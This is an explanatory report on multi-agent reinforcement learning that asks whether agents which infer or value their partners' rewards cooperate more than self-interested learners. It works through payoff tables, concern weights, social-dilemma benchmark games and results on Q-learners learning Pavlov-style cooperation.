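# Do agents that model each other's rewards and motives cooperate more than self-interested learners?

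## The question and the ideas it rests on

Multi-agent reinforcement learning is the study of programs that learn by trial and error in a world they share with other learners. Each program, or agent, receives a numerical reward and gradually changes its behaviour to collect more of it. When every agent pursues only its own reward, the outcome can be bad for all of them. Researchers have tried to prevent this by building agents that predict one another, infer one another's goals, count another's gain partly as their own, or communicate. Whether such agents cooperate more than self-interested ones depends on the game and on what the designers added, and a game with two players and two moves is enough to show why.

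### Two learners in a prisoner's dilemma

In the prisoner's dilemma two players each choose to cooperate or to defect, without knowing what the other will choose. Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher devised the game at the RAND Corporation. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner’s Dilemma*, they persuaded a couple of colleagues in early 1950 to play it a hundred times in succession. The story about prisoners and their sentences came from Albert Tucker, who wanted to make the idea accessible to an audience of psychologists. Albarracin, Pae and colleagues (2026), in *Empathy Modeling in Active Inference Agents for Perspective-Taking and Alignment*, have artificial agents play it for the following payoffs (the row player's comes first):

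| | Partner cooperates | Partner defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Cooperate** | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| **Defect** | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

*A review of cooperation in multi-agent learning* (Du, Leibo and colleagues, 2023) gives the conventional names for the four numbers: the temptation to defect alone (5), the reward for mutual cooperation (3), the punishment for mutual defection (1) and the sucker's payoff for cooperating alone (0). Twice the reward must also exceed the sum of the temptation and the sucker's payoff. Here 6 exceeds 5, so two players cannot do better than steady cooperation by taking turns exploiting each other.

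If the partner cooperates, the row player gets 5 by defecting and 3 by cooperating. If the partner defects, the row player gets 1 by defecting and 0 by cooperating. Defecting is better in both cases, so the row player doesn't need to predict the partner's choice. The partner faces the same payoffs, so two players who each reason correctly get 1 each, when they could have had 3 each by cooperating. This makes the game a social dilemma, in which each player gains by acting selfishly but all are worse off if all do so.

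A simple learner averages its payoffs instead of reasoning like this, and the averages also favor defection. If the partner cooperates with probability *p*, cooperating earns 3*p* on average and defecting earns 5*p* + (1 − *p*), or 1 + 4*p*. The advantage of defecting is therefore 1 + *p*, which is positive for every *p* and largest against a partner who always cooperates. *Active Player Modeling in the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma* gives the example of a partner who cooperates half the time, against whom cooperation earns 1.5 on average and defection earns 3.

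### How a self-interested learner arrives at defection

Reinforcement learning describes an agent's situation with a set of states the world can be in, a set of actions, a rule giving the probability of each next state, and a reward for each step. A discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less than immediate ones. A policy is a rule that assigns probabilities to actions in each state, and the agent looks for one that brings the highest expected sum of discounted rewards.

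Q-learning is one of the oldest ways to find such a policy. The agent keeps an estimate, Q, of the long-run reward from taking each action in each state and behaving as well as it can afterwards. Suppose it takes action *a* in state *s*, receives reward *r* and lands in state *s′*. It then revises its estimate, in the form Du and colleagues give:

$$Q(s,a) \leftarrow (1-\alpha)\,Q(s,a) + \alpha\,\big[\,r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s',a')\,\big]$$

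The bracketed term is a new estimate, equal to the reward just received plus the discounted value of the best next action. The learning rate α sets how far the old estimate moves towards the new one.

Suppose a Q-learner plays the prisoner's dilemma with no memory of past rounds, so there is only one state. Let α be 0.1, γ be 0.9, and the estimated value of each action be 2. If the agent defects and its partner cooperates, the reward is 5, and the estimate for defecting rises to 0.9 × 2 + 0.1 × (5 + 0.9 × 2) = 1.8 + 0.68 = 2.48. If the agent had cooperated instead, the reward would have been 3, and the estimate for cooperating would have risen less, to 2.28.

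Over many rounds, the gap between the two estimates tends towards the gap in average reward, the same 1 + *p*. An agent that favours its higher estimate therefore defects more and more often, and so does its partner if it learns in the same way. As each defects more, the other's reward falls, but defection always has the higher average reward. An actual run can depart from this pattern for a while because the estimates follow noisy samples.

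This argument assumes that the agent forgets earlier rounds. Suppose instead that it remembers the last round and its partner plays tit-for-tat, which cooperates first and then copies the other player's previous move. With γ at 0.9, always cooperating is worth 3 / (1 − 0.9) = 30, while always defecting earns 5 once and 1 in every later round, for a discounted total of 14. A purely selfish agent with some foresight should therefore cooperate with this partner. Since self-interest does not necessarily lead two learners to defect in every version of the game, an experimenter has to establish what selfish learners do in the version being tested before crediting an improvement to anything else.

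Many recent experiments instead train the selfish baseline with proximal policy optimization (PPO), which adjusts the policy directly. PPO makes an action more likely when the results that followed were better than the agent expected and less likely when they were worse, and it limits how much one update can change the policy. *Self-Referenced Social Preferences* (Mohamed, Kotamreddy and Jose, 2026) builds on PPO because it is common in recent work on sequential social dilemmas, in which cooperation is a pattern of behaviour learned over many steps.

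### Why other learners make the world unstable

Settings with several agents are usually described as Markov games. These differ from the single-agent case in that the next state depends on what all the agents do together and each agent has its own reward function. Du and colleagues sort these games by how the agents' rewards relate. If all agents share one reward, they form a team. If the rewards sum to zero, one agent's gain is another's loss. Between these lie mixed-motive games, such as the prisoner's dilemma, where agents have reasons both to cooperate and to compete. Concern for others matters mainly in mixed-motive games, because teammates already share a reward and a two-player zero-sum game has no joint gain to protect.

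The simplest way to train agents in a Markov game is to have each one run its own Q-learning and treat the others as part of the environment. For a single agent in an environment with fixed rules, Q-learning provably converges to the correct values under certain conditions, including a finite number of states and actions. Other learning agents break the assumption of fixed rules, because every improvement in one agent's policy changes what the rest experience. This problem is called non-stationarity.

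With the payoffs above, defecting earns an average of 4.2 a round while a partner cooperates 80% of the time, but only 1.4 if the partner's own learning lowers that rate to 10%. The agent's old estimate is then three times the current value, although the rules of the game have not changed. This does little harm in the one-shot dilemma, because defection always earns more than cooperation. In a game where cooperating pays only if the partner is likely to cooperate too, the same change can make the better action the worse one. An agent that models its partner may be able to predict the change.

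### Four things that "modelling others" can mean

The phrase "agents that model each other's rewards and motives" covers four abilities, and an agent can have any of them without the others. Throughout this report, saying that a learner "wants" something means only that its reward function scores that thing highly, and implies nothing about feelings.

**Predicting what another will do.** An opponent model assigns probabilities to the partner's next action, given the history so far. An agent can use one without considering why the partner acts or caring how the partner fares. In a single round of the prisoner's dilemma, even a perfect forecast is useless to a selfish agent, because defecting gives it a higher payoff however likely the partner is to cooperate. Over many rounds, a forecast can be more useful, provided it covers how the partner will respond to the agent's current action.

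**Inferring what another wants.** An agent's motives can't be determined from its behaviour alone. A partner who defects may want the payoff of 5 or may only fear the payoff of 0, and these two kinds of partner could respond quite differently to a reassuring history. The classic method, inverse reinforcement learning, assumes a model of how the other agent decides and searches for rewards that would make its observed behaviour sensible. Mohamed and colleagues instead have an agent learn a model of its own reward and apply it to what it sees happening to others.

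**Giving weight to what another wants.** Here the partner's reward enters the agent's own objective. With a concern weight λ between 0 and 1, agent *i* values an outcome at

$$u_i = (1-\lambda)\,r_i + \lambda\,r_j$$

where *r*ᵢ is its own reward and *r*ⱼ the partner's. (Albarracin and colleagues write the same blend in terms of expected costs, which their agents minimise.) At λ = 0 the agent is purely self-interested, and at 1 it attends only to the partner. Halfway between, at 0.5, mutual cooperation is still worth 3, while an outcome in which one side exploits the other is worth 2.5 to the agent whichever side it is on. Cooperating now beats defecting by 3 to 2.5 against a cooperator and by 2.5 to 1 against a defector, so the dilemma is gone. At λ = 0.1 it is still there: defecting wins by 4.5 to 3 and by 1 to 0.5.

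The environment still gives the original rewards. An agent with λ = 0.5 that meets a committed defector keeps cooperating and values the outcome at 2.5, but receives nothing. A concern weight is one of several rules for including others' outcomes in an agent's objective, which economists call social preferences. Another such rule penalises the agent for getting less or more than the others.

**Telling another what one wants.** If an agent's partner has reason to believe its messages, the agent can say what it wants and the partner doesn't have to infer it. Teammates with a shared reward gain nothing by misleading each other. In the prisoner's dilemma, a selfish agent wants its partner to cooperate whether or not it plans to cooperate itself, so it has the same motive to promise cooperation even when the promise is false. This is the problem with cheap talk, which means messages that don't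 directly affect anyone's reward and don't bind anyone.

### Knowing how another fares and caring about it

Psychologists make a similar distinction within human empathy. In *Strategic Regulation of Empathy*, Weisz and Cikara describe three components. Affective empathy is feeling what another person feels, cognitive empathy is considering their thoughts and experiences, and motivational empathy is wanting to promote their well-being or relieve their suffering. The three often occur together, but not always. In the review's example, a parent whose child is upset at being refused a second bowl of ice cream understands the distress and wants to cheer the child up, but probably does not share much of the pain.

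Knowing what others want and caring about them can have opposite effects. Weisz and Cikara report an experiment on a hypothetical sale of gas, in which the most the buyer could pay was less than the least the seller would accept, so they could not reach a deal on price alone. Taking the other side's perspective helped participants create and claim resources, but empathic concern undermined their success. In another experiment, where success depended on building coalitions or alliances, empathic concern was associated with success and perspective-taking was not.

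Both parts of the distinction apply to learning agents. For Mohamed and colleagues, cognitive empathy is estimating how another agent is doing, which an agent does by inferring the other's rewards. Motivational empathy is the drive to care about the other's welfare and act on it, which comes from a social preference. They criticize earlier work for modelling only the drive, since its designers gave each agent the others' rewards as numbers and left nothing to estimate. Albarracin and colleagues make the same distinction but also count predicting a partner's actions as cognitive empathy. They leave affective sharing out of their model. Communication has no obvious place in this scheme, because the agent itself tells others what it wants.

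Knowledge without concern is compatible with exploitation, and also with spite, which in the terms of Albarracin and colleagues is a negative weight on the partner's outcome. Concern without knowledge has nothing accurate to act on. It would be odd, then, if one experiment could settle whether "empathic" agents cooperate more, and the experiments do in fact switch on different abilities. The agents in these two papers already differ a good deal:

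| Agent | Predicts partner's actions | Source of partner's rewards | Gives them weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain PPO learner | no | none | no |
| Agent of Albarracin and colleagues, λ = 0 | yes | known payoff table | no |
| The same agent, λ above 0 | yes | known payoff table | yes |
| True-reward learner of Mohamed and colleagues | no | the actual rewards, during training | yes |
| Self-referenced learner of Mohamed and colleagues | no | its own estimate | yes |

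None of these agents sends messages, though other experiments add a channel for them. The plain PPO learner differs from the self-referenced learner in both the estimate of the partner's rewards and the concern for them, so comparing the two can't isolate the effect of either. Comparing the self-referenced learner with the true-reward learner comes closer to testing the estimate, because both care about the partner and they differ mainly in where they get the partner's rewards. Moving λ away from 0 in an agent that already predicts its partner tests the concern. One of these factors can increase cooperation in a game where the other does not.

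## Choosing a game in which a difference can show

A game's payoffs limit what concern for another agent can change, whatever learning method the agents use. For a game with two players and two moves, write R for the reward for mutual cooperation, P for the punishment for mutual defection, T for the temptation payoff from defecting against a cooperator, and S for the sucker's payoff from cooperating with a defector. A selfish player needs to compare only two pairs of these numbers. If T is larger than R, it gains by exploiting a partner who cooperates. If P is larger than S, it does better to defect against a partner who defects. Leibo, Zambaldi and colleagues (2017), in *Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning in Sequential Social Dilemmas*, call the first motive greed and the second fear. A game can contain both motives, either one alone, or neither, which gives four classes of game.

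| Game | Both cooperate (R) | Cooperate alone (S) | Defect alone (T) | Both defect (P) | Reason to defect |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmony | 4 | 2 | 3 | 1 | none |
| Stag hunt | 4 | 0 | 3 | 1 | fear |
| Snowdrift | 3 | 1 | 4 | 0 | greed |
| Prisoner's dilemma | 3 | 0 | 4 | 1 | greed and fear |

The harmony payoffs are only an illustration. The payoffs in the last three rows come from Leibo and colleagues, who call snowdrift by its other name, Chicken. They also require a social dilemma to have R greater than both P and S, and 2R greater than T + S. All four games meet these conditions, so harmony fails to be a dilemma only because nobody has a reason to defect.

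### What concern could change in each class

In the harmony game, a selfish player does best by cooperating whatever its partner does, and cooperating also benefits the partner most. Concern for the partner therefore can't change the best action. If concerned agents outscore selfish ones in such a game, the cause must be something other than the incentives, such as one method learning faster.

In the stag hunt, two hunters can catch a stag together, or either can catch a hare alone. The game has two stable outcomes: both hunt the stag, or both hunt hares. If its partner hunts the stag, an agent gets 4 for joining in and 3 for hunting a hare. If its partner hunts a hare, the agent gets 1 for doing the same and 0 for hunting the stag alone. Selfish learners may reach either outcome, depending on how they start and what they happen to try. An agent that cares about its partner's reward needs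 less confidence in the partner before the stag is worth the risk, so concern can change which outcome the learners reach. A good forecast or a believable message can have the same effect without concern.

In the snowdrift game, two drivers face the same blocked road, and each would rather the other shovelled. A selfish driver's best reply is to do the opposite of what the partner does. If one shovels and the other waits, they get 1 and 4, a total of 5, compared with 3 each, a total of 6, if both shovel. A selfish pair that settles into these roles therefore loses little in total, so concern for the partner may mainly affect who does the work. If each driver puts weight λ on the partner's payoff and 1 − λ on their own, exploiting a cooperator is worth 4(1 − λ) + λ, or 4 − 3λ. This falls below the 3 from shovelling together once λ exceeds one third, and then both drivers shovel.

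*Learning to Balance Altruism and Self-interest Based on Empathy in Mixed-Motive Games* (Kong, Huang and colleagues, 2024) turns both of these games into grid worlds for four agents. A hare is worth 1. A stag takes at least two agents to catch and is worth 10, split equally among those who catch it. An agent that clears a snowdrift loses 4, but every agent, including that one, gains 6. Clearing the drift therefore brings a net gain of 2, so even a selfish agent has a reason to do it if it expects nobody else to.

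Of the games considered here, only the prisoner's dilemma makes defecting best for a selfish player whatever the partner does. Enough concern for the partner can reverse this. When the temptation T is 4, the incentives to defect against a defector (fear) and to exploit a cooperator (greed) both disappear at a concern weight λ of 0.25. When T is 5, as in the experiments of Albarracin and colleagues, fear disappears once λ passes 0.2, but greed lasts until 0.4. At λ = 0.3, exploiting a cooperator is worth 3.5 against 3 for cooperating, while cooperating with a defector is worth 1.5 against 1 for defecting. The agent now does best by doing the opposite of its partner, so under its own objective it is playing a snowdrift game. An experimenter who tries only one concern weight could easily land on the wrong side of a threshold and conclude that concern does nothing.

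In the harmony game and in a single round of the prisoner's dilemma, a selfish agent has the same best action whatever its opponent does, so predicting the opponent doesn't help. In the stag hunt and the snowdrift game, the best action depends on what the opponent will do. A test of opponent models therefore needs a game from one of these last two classes, or a game with many rounds.

### When cooperating takes many steps

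Most recent experiments use sequential social dilemmas, in which agents typically move around a small grid for dozens or hundreds of steps. Leibo and colleagues introduced the term and a test for whether a game qualifies. They sort learned policies into cooperating and defecting ones, play them against one another, and use the average returns as the payoffs R, S, T and P. The game qualifies if these payoffs meet the conditions for a two-move dilemma. Sorting the policies takes some judgement, because a policy can be more or less cooperative and the test needs a cutoff.

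They applied the test to two games of their own. In Gathering, two agents collect apples worth 1 each, and an apple reappears some time after an agent takes it. Each agent can also fire a beam, and two hits remove the other agent from the game for a while. Hits earn no reward, but removing the other agent leaves all the apples to the shooter. Cooperation here means leaving the other agent alone. After 40 million training steps, the agents fired often in settings where apples were slow to reappear or where hits removed a rival for a long time, and less often where apples were plentiful.

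Cooperation in Wolfpack requires coordination. Two wolves chase a prey, and when either touches it, every wolf within a set radius gets a reward. Each wolf gets more if both are close by; the idea is that two can guard a carcass from scavengers better than one. Hunting alone is tempting because a wolf doesn't have to find its partner first. The agents learned two ways to cooperate: some met first and then hunted, and others found the prey and waited beside it. The Gathering settings that were dilemmas usually had the payoff table of a prisoner's dilemma, while Wolfpack produced all three kinds of dilemma, depending on the radius and the size of the group reward.

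The study's machine learning methods are now dated. Its agents were Q-learners whose neural networks had, by default, two hidden layers of 32 units. But one result still matters for choosing a game. Agents with larger networks were less cooperative in Gathering and more cooperative in Wolfpack. Leibo and colleagues attribute this to differences in how hard the behaviours are to learn. In Gathering, picking apples peacefully hardly depends on the other agent, while hitting a moving rival takes skill. In Wolfpack, hunting alone is easier to learn than hunting together. *Understanding Agent Cooperation* (Leibo, Lanctot and colleagues, 2017), DeepMind's plain-language account of the work, concludes that a greater capacity for complex strategies can produce either more cooperation or less.

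Other changes to the agents each had the same effect in both games. Agents that discounted the future less defected more, and agents that learned from a larger store of past experience defected less. Any of these changes could confound a test of agents that model others. Modeling a partner usually adds network capacity, so if cooperation rises or falls, the extra capacity may be part of the reason.

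### Five games in current use

Adam Lerer and Alexander Peysakhovich introduced the **Coin Game** in 2017. A red player and a blue player move around a small grid that holds a red or a blue coin. A player gains 1 point for taking any coin, but if the coin is the other player's colour, the other player loses 2. Players again cooperate through restraint, by leaving each other's coins alone. The temptation to take them is constant because, as *Warmth and competence in human-agent cooperation* (2022) points out, taking any available coin is always rewarding in the short term.

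Suppose both players take every coin they can reach, and each coin is equally likely to have either colour. Out of 100 coins, the players gain 100 by collecting them. About 50 of those coins have the other player's colour, and that player loses 2 for each one, so the expected total is zero. If each player takes only its own colour, 100 coins bring a total of 100, but collecting is slower because a player may have to cross the grid while its partner stands next to the coin. For a three-by-three grid, *Proximal Learning With Opponent-Learning Awareness* (2022) gives the highest average reward from cooperating as one third per time step. Counting only immediate payoffs, an agent with concern weight λ values taking its partner's coin at (1 − λ) − 2λ, or 1 − 3λ, so it should leave the coin once λ is above one third.

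Not every Coin Game has these rules. Kong and colleagues use a five-by-five grid with one coin, which goes to a random player if both arrive together. In *Discovering Update Rules for Opponent Shaping in General-Sum Games* (2026), the grid holds one coin of each colour, and two players who reach the same coin both get 1, while its owner also loses 2. *Principal-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2024) changes the rules more, giving a player 1 for its own colour and 0.2 for the other, with no penalty for anyone. Two greedy players would average about 0.6 per coin instead of zero, which leaves much less room for a better method to show an advantage.

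**Escape Room.** Yang, Li and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to Incentivize Other Learning Agents*, designed this game, in which cooperation consists of volunteering. In the version that Mohamed and colleagues use, each agent chooses at every step to stay put, pull a lever or stand at the door. Pulling the lever costs 1. If enough agents pull it in the same step, the door opens and every agent standing there gets 10. (The original game charges 1 for any change of position, so a failed dash to the door costs something too.) The number of pullers needed, M, is half the number of agents N, rounded up. With five agents, three must pay 1 each so that two can earn 10 each, and the best possible total for the group is

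$$10(N-M)-M = 10\times 2-3 = 17$$

A selfish agent has no reason to pull, because the reward of 10 always goes to another agent. Yang and colleagues found that no agent trained by standard independent learning earned a positive reward.

The group's total of 17 is split unevenly. The two agents at the door collect 20 between them, while each of the three volunteers ends the episode with −1, which is worse than the 0 it would have had if nobody had moved. All five agents benefit only if they take turns over many episodes, which would bring each of them 3.4 per episode on average. More volunteering isn't always better, because if all five pull, nobody is at the door and the group loses 5. Several agents also have to care about others at the same time, since an agent that pulls loses 1 but helps the pair at the door only if two others pull too.

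**Clean Up** comes from *Inequity aversion improves cooperation in intertemporal social dilemmas* (Hughes, Leibo and colleagues, 2018). Agents earn a reward of 1 for each apple they eat in a field. Waste builds up in a body of water elsewhere on the map, slowing apple growth and stopping it beyond a certain level. Agents cooperate by cleaning up the waste, but this earns no reward and keeps them away from the field, so each is tempted to stay among the apples while others clean. In the original game, each episode starts with the waste just past the critical level, so no apples grow until an agent cleans.

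How much cleaning the group has to do depends on the version of the game. In Kong and colleagues' version, apples grow fastest when the river is clean, and growth falls linearly to zero when half the river is polluted, so polluting a quarter of it halves the supply of apples. Willis, Du and colleagues (2025), in *Quantifying the Self-Interest Level of Markov Social Dilemmas*, use seven agents, and at least two have to clean at the same time to reduce the pollution. In *SocialJax*, a suite of nine such games by Guo, Shi and colleagues (2025), at least three agents have to cooperate for apples to grow. An agent that starts cleaning alone in these versions brings little or no benefit to itself or the others, so it has little to learn from.

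Meulemans and colleagues introduced **CleanUp-Lite**, a reduced version of CleanUp, in 2025. Two agents share a grid of four by five cells, with one column as the orchard and another as the river. Apples are worth 1 and appear less often as dirt accumulates. Either agent can also zap the other for five rounds from up to two cells away. *Cooperation Without Shared Rewards via Reciprocal Q-Augmentation* (Morri, Abusitta and colleagues, 2026) describes the game as a mixture of a dilemma and a coordination problem, with no single strategy that counts as defecting. An agent may zap its partner or refuse to clean, but both can hurt the agent itself, since a zapped partner cleans less and dirt reduces the agent's own supply of apples. The total reward may be highest when one agent cleans and the other picks, but the cleaner then gets no reward, and so no feedback that its work was useful. A low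 score can therefore result as easily from a failure to divide the work as from selfishness.

**Commons Harvest.** Apples are again worth 1, but here they grow back only near other apples. In the rules of Guo and colleagues, the chance that an apple reappears at an empty spot in a given step depends on how many apples remain within a radius of two cells:

| Apples nearby | Chance per step | Average wait if nothing else changes |
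|---|---|---|
| 3 or more | 0.025 | 40 steps |
| 2 | 0.005 | 200 steps |
| 1 | 0.001 | 1,000 steps |
| 0 | 0 | never |

An agent that eats an apple gets all of its value, but the slower regrowth affects everyone. Cooperating therefore means showing restraint, above all by leaving the last apples in a patch. Hughes and colleagues contrast this commons dilemma, where an individual has to give up a benefit that would deplete a shared resource, with Clean Up, a public goods dilemma where an individual has to make a sacrifice to provide one. An agent that does nothing would therefore be showing restraint in the apple game but free-riding in Clean Up.

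Many versions of Commons Harvest also include a beam for punishing others. In Mohamed and colleagues' version, firing the beam subtracts 1 from the shooter's reward and being hit subtracts 50, the value of 50 apples. Agents can use such a beam to deter overeating, but a few careless shots can also outweigh everything the group gains from restraint.

### Checking that a game is a dilemma

A payoff table needs a dimension for each player, so Hughes and colleagues use a Schelling diagram for games with many players. The horizontal axis shows how many of the other agents cooperate. One line shows the remaining agent's payoff if it cooperates, and a second line shows its payoff if it defects.

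For two players, the diagram contains the same information as the table. In the prisoner's dilemma above, the cooperation line rises from 0, when the partner defects, to 3, when the partner cooperates. The defection line rises from 1 to 4 and is higher throughout. A defection line above the cooperation line indicates fear on the left and greed on the right. In the stag hunt the lines cross, because cooperation rises from 0 to 4 and defection from 1 to 3. A dilemma needs fear or greed, and the right-hand end of the cooperation line must also be higher than the left-hand ends of both lines, so that an agent does better when everyone cooperates than when everyone defects or when it cooperates alone.

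To draw the lines for a grid world, the experimenter first needs agents that cooperate and agents that defect. Hughes and colleagues produced them by changing the environment. In the harvest game they prevented some agents from taking apples where few were left, and in Clean Up they made some agents unable to clean and gave the rest a small group reward. Guo and colleagues trained their cooperators on the whole group's reward and their defectors on individual reward. *OpenSocialJax* (2026) used a language model, GPT-6-Luna, in both roles. The instructions differed only in telling cooperators to care about the whole group and defectors to care only about themselves. The defectors could still clean, so this diagram compares concern for the group with self-interest more directly than one in which defectors cannot clean.

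These choices affect the result. Willis and colleagues found that in Commons Harvest an agent always gains by defecting, however many others cooperate, so greed is a motive to defect. In the open-map version of Guo and colleagues, an agent does better to cooperate if all the others do, and only fear of defectors gives it a reason to defect. Findings on the Coin Game also disagree, with Kong and colleagues finding both greed and fear and Guo and colleagues reporting only fear. The studies used different maps and different policies to represent cooperation and defection. A Schelling diagram describes a game as played with particular policies, and a different pair of policies might put the same game in another class.

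The check can also rule a game out, as it did with Externality Mushrooms, a game for five agents whose rewards make it look like a dilemma. A red mushroom gives 1 to the agent that eats it, and a green one gives 2 divided among all five, so the eater gets only 0.4. Selfish agents trained in the ordinary way ate red mushrooms almost exclusively and did poorly. But Willis and colleagues' diagram showed that agents were generally better off with the cooperative policy, and that the group did best with one defector. Eating a mushroom makes more of the same colour grow, so an agent that eats green ones now will profit later as others eat the new ones. This makes eating green the better plan even for a selfish agent. The learners missed this because the benefit arrives many steps later. They found it only when the researchers started training with one player and gradually added more.

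### What makes a game informative

A game is informative only if selfish learners do badly in it, but the mushroom game shows that a low score is not enough. If they fail because the game is hard to learn, a method that adds concern for others could appear to solve a dilemma when it has only made learning easier. A diagram, or a calculation like the one for Escape Room, must also show that the selfish learners' incentives cause the failure.

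The learners must also be able to reach a better outcome, or every method will fail alike. In Escape Room that outcome is known exactly. In other games, researchers often estimate what is possible by training agents on the group's reward. Guo and colleagues report that this raised the collective return from 39 to 164 in their version of the Coin Game, from 67 to 420 on the open map of Commons Harvest, and from 0 to 970 in Clean Up. These figures are only lower bounds on what is possible, because an agent can hardly tell which of its own actions helped when everyone receives the same reward. In Clean Up, agents that shared only part of their rewards reached 1,780.

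When agents have to infer how others are doing, the others' gains must also be visible. Mohamed and colleagues chose games in which rewards come from events that an onlooker can see, such as eating an apple or reaching an open door, and in their main experiments each event was worth the same to every agent. Losses are harder to see in the Coin Game, because the loss of 2 falls on a player who may be nowhere near the coin. In Clean Up, an agent at the river appears to be gaining nothing just when its work is about to benefit everyone. Researchers who give agents the others' true rewards can ignore visibility. But in a test of reward inference, if nothing an agent can see depends on how well its partner is doing, no method could succeed, so a failure is not evidence against the method.

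## Finding out what self-interested learners do by themselves

More recent research has found settings in which two purely selfish Q-learners cooperate nearly all the time, and has proved that this can happen, although many comparisons assume that selfish learners will defect in the prisoner's dilemma. Early evidence supported that assumption. Sandholm and Crites (1996), in *Multiagent reinforcement learning in the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma*, tested Q-learning in the repeated game, considering it well suited to play against an unknown opponent because it needs no model of its environment. *Numerical analysis of a reinforcement learning model with the dynamic aspiration level* (2010) lists their study among several in which reinforcement learners had generally been unsuccessful in social dilemmas.

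### The Pavlov rule

A learner that remembers one round can be in four situations: both players cooperated, both defected, it exploited its partner, or its partner exploited it. A rule for playing assigns a move to each, which makes 16 possible rules. Only three of them can be stable when both learners follow the same one and rarely experiment:

| Last round | Always defect | Grim trigger | Pavlov |
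|---|---|---|---|
| Both cooperated | defect | cooperate | cooperate |
| Both defected | defect | defect | cooperate |
| One of each | defect | defect | defect |

A player using Pavlov, also called win-stay, lose-shift, repeats its move after getting one of the two higher payoffs and switches after getting one of the two lower ones. If one of two Pavlov players defects by accident, both defect in the next round and then return to cooperation. After one such accident, two grim-trigger players keep defecting until both cooperate by accident in the same round. Tit-for-tat, the best-known cooperative rule, is not stable for these learners.

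Pavlov is stable only if a single defection doesn't pay. With T, R, P and S for the temptation, reward, punishment and sucker's payoffs, a player who defects against a Pavlov partner gains T − R at once. In the next round both defect, so the player gets P instead of R. With little experimentation, the defection is therefore a bad deal when

$$\gamma > \frac{T-R}{R-P}$$

With payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, the gain is 2 and the later loss is also 2, so no discount factor γ below 1 is high enough. If T is 4 instead of 5, any γ above 0.5 is high enough.

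### From constant defection to steady cooperation

Even where Pavlov is stable, constant defection is stable too. Bertrand, Duque and colleagues (2025) proved in *Self-Play Q-Learners Can Provably Collude in the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma* that learners that start by defecting can still move away from constant defection. Their proof assumes self-play in which both players use and update the same table of Q-values.

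In their experiments T is 3.8, R is 3.6, P is 2 and S is 1.8, with a discount factor of 0.6. The temptation reward is only slightly higher than the reward for mutual cooperation, and Pavlov is stable for any discount factor above 0.125. The proof uses three long-run values. Mutual defection forever is worth 2 / 0.4 = 5, and mutual cooperation forever is worth 3.6 / 0.4 = 9. Alternating between mutual defection and mutual cooperation, starting with defection, is worth 6.5.

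The simplest version of the theorem has no exploration, so both players always take the action with the higher estimate. They start from mutual defection, with defection rated higher in every situation. The other conditions concern the starting estimates for cooperating:

- After mutual defection, the estimate must lie between 5 and 6.5.
- After mutual cooperation, it must lie between 6.5 and 9, and it must exceed the starting estimate for defecting after mutual defection.

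These estimates are optimistic. Against a partner who always defects, cooperating once and then defecting is worth only 1.8 + 0.6 × 5 = 4.8.

Suppose the estimates after mutual defection are 7 for defecting and 6 for cooperating, and those after mutual cooperation are 8.5 and 8. With a learning rate of 0.1, the Q-learning update gives the following path:

| Round | Last round | Both players now | Estimate that changes | New value |
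|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | both defected | defect | defecting after mutual defection | 6.92 |
| 17 | both defected | defect | the same | just under 6 |
| 18 | both defected | cooperate | cooperating after mutual defection | 6.27 |
| 19 | both cooperated | defect | defecting after mutual cooperation | 8.23 |
| 20 | both defected | cooperate | cooperating after mutual defection | 6.50 |
| 21 | both cooperated | defect | defecting after mutual cooperation | 7.99 |
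| 22 | both defected | cooperate | cooperating after mutual defection | 6.69 |
| 23 | both cooperated | cooperate | cooperating after mutual cooperation | 8.04 |

Both players defect for the first 17 rounds, so only their estimate for defecting after mutual defection changes. Its distance from 5 shrinks by 4% a round until the estimate falls below 6, their unchanged estimate for cooperating. They then cooperate once, but after mutual cooperation their estimate is still higher for defecting (8.5) than for cooperating (8), so they defect again. Bertrand and colleagues call this alternating rule lose-shift. Each defection after mutual cooperation earns a reward of 2 and lowers the estimate of 8.5, which falls below 8 after two such defections. From round 22 the players cooperate every time, and their estimate for cooperating after mutual cooperation climbs towards 9.

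The players can fail to learn steady cooperation if their starting estimates are too low. If the estimate for cooperating after mutual defection starts below 5, the estimate for defecting never drops to that level, and the players never try cooperating. If the estimate for cooperating after mutual cooperation starts below 6.5, they can get stuck alternating. A smaller learning rate leads to the same outcome here, but more slowly. At 0.01, the first phase lasts 173 rounds instead of 17.

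The theorem's conditions are sufficient but not necessary. Bertrand and colleagues suggest letting the learner play at random first to get its starting values. In their game, this gives 7.25 for defecting and 7.05 for cooperating in every situation. These values are outside the theorem's limits, but calculating the updates by hand still gives steady cooperation from the tenth round on.

A second theorem shows that players who explore reach either Pavlov or lose-shift with high probability if the learning rate and the exploration rate ε are both small enough. In simulations of 2,000 rounds, with 100 runs for each combination of settings, smaller values of both made cooperation more likely, and no run reached cooperation at ε = 0.2. Here ε is the chance of taking the action with the lower estimate. Most other studies define it as the chance of picking at random, which selects the action with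 the higher estimate half the time, so 0.2 here corresponds to 0.4 there. Bertrand and colleagues also trained a small neural network in place of the table, first against a random partner and then against itself. It reached Pavlov after about 6,000 iterations.

The shared table makes this much easier. Without exploration, two players who start from mutual defection and read their moves from the same table always make the same move. They never receive the temptation payoff or the sucker's payoff, so they can't learn to defect out of greed or fear.

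### Two learners with separate tables

Barfuss and Meylahn (2023), in *Intrinsic fluctuations of reinforcement learning promote cooperation*, gave each player its own table and random starting values. They used Expected SARSA, a close relative of Q-learning that values the next situation by the agent's average behavior, including exploration, rather than by its best action. Payoffs were 1.5, 1, 0 and −0.2. With a discount factor of 0.98, a learning rate of 0.1 and an exploration rate of 0.01, the pairs came to cooperate almost always, but this took on the order of a million rounds.

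To find out why, they removed the noise from learning by basing each update on an action's exact average result against the partner's current rule, instead of its result in a single round. Pavlov then emerged from at most 40–50% of the starting values, and only when the learning and exploration rates were both below about 0.1. When they restored some noise by letting agents learn from batches of a few thousand rounds, the share rose above 80%, and the agents needed about a tenth as many rounds as those that learned from every round separately.

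Better information therefore made these learners less cooperative. Barfuss and Meylahn hypothesize that noise makes pairs abandon all three stable rules, but Pavlov least often, so more pairs end up using Pavlov over time. They also suggest that Sandholm and Crites used too few rounds and too little exploration to see much cooperation between two learners. The exploration rate has to be moderate, since very little exploration slowed learning and a rate of 0.3 led to low cooperation.

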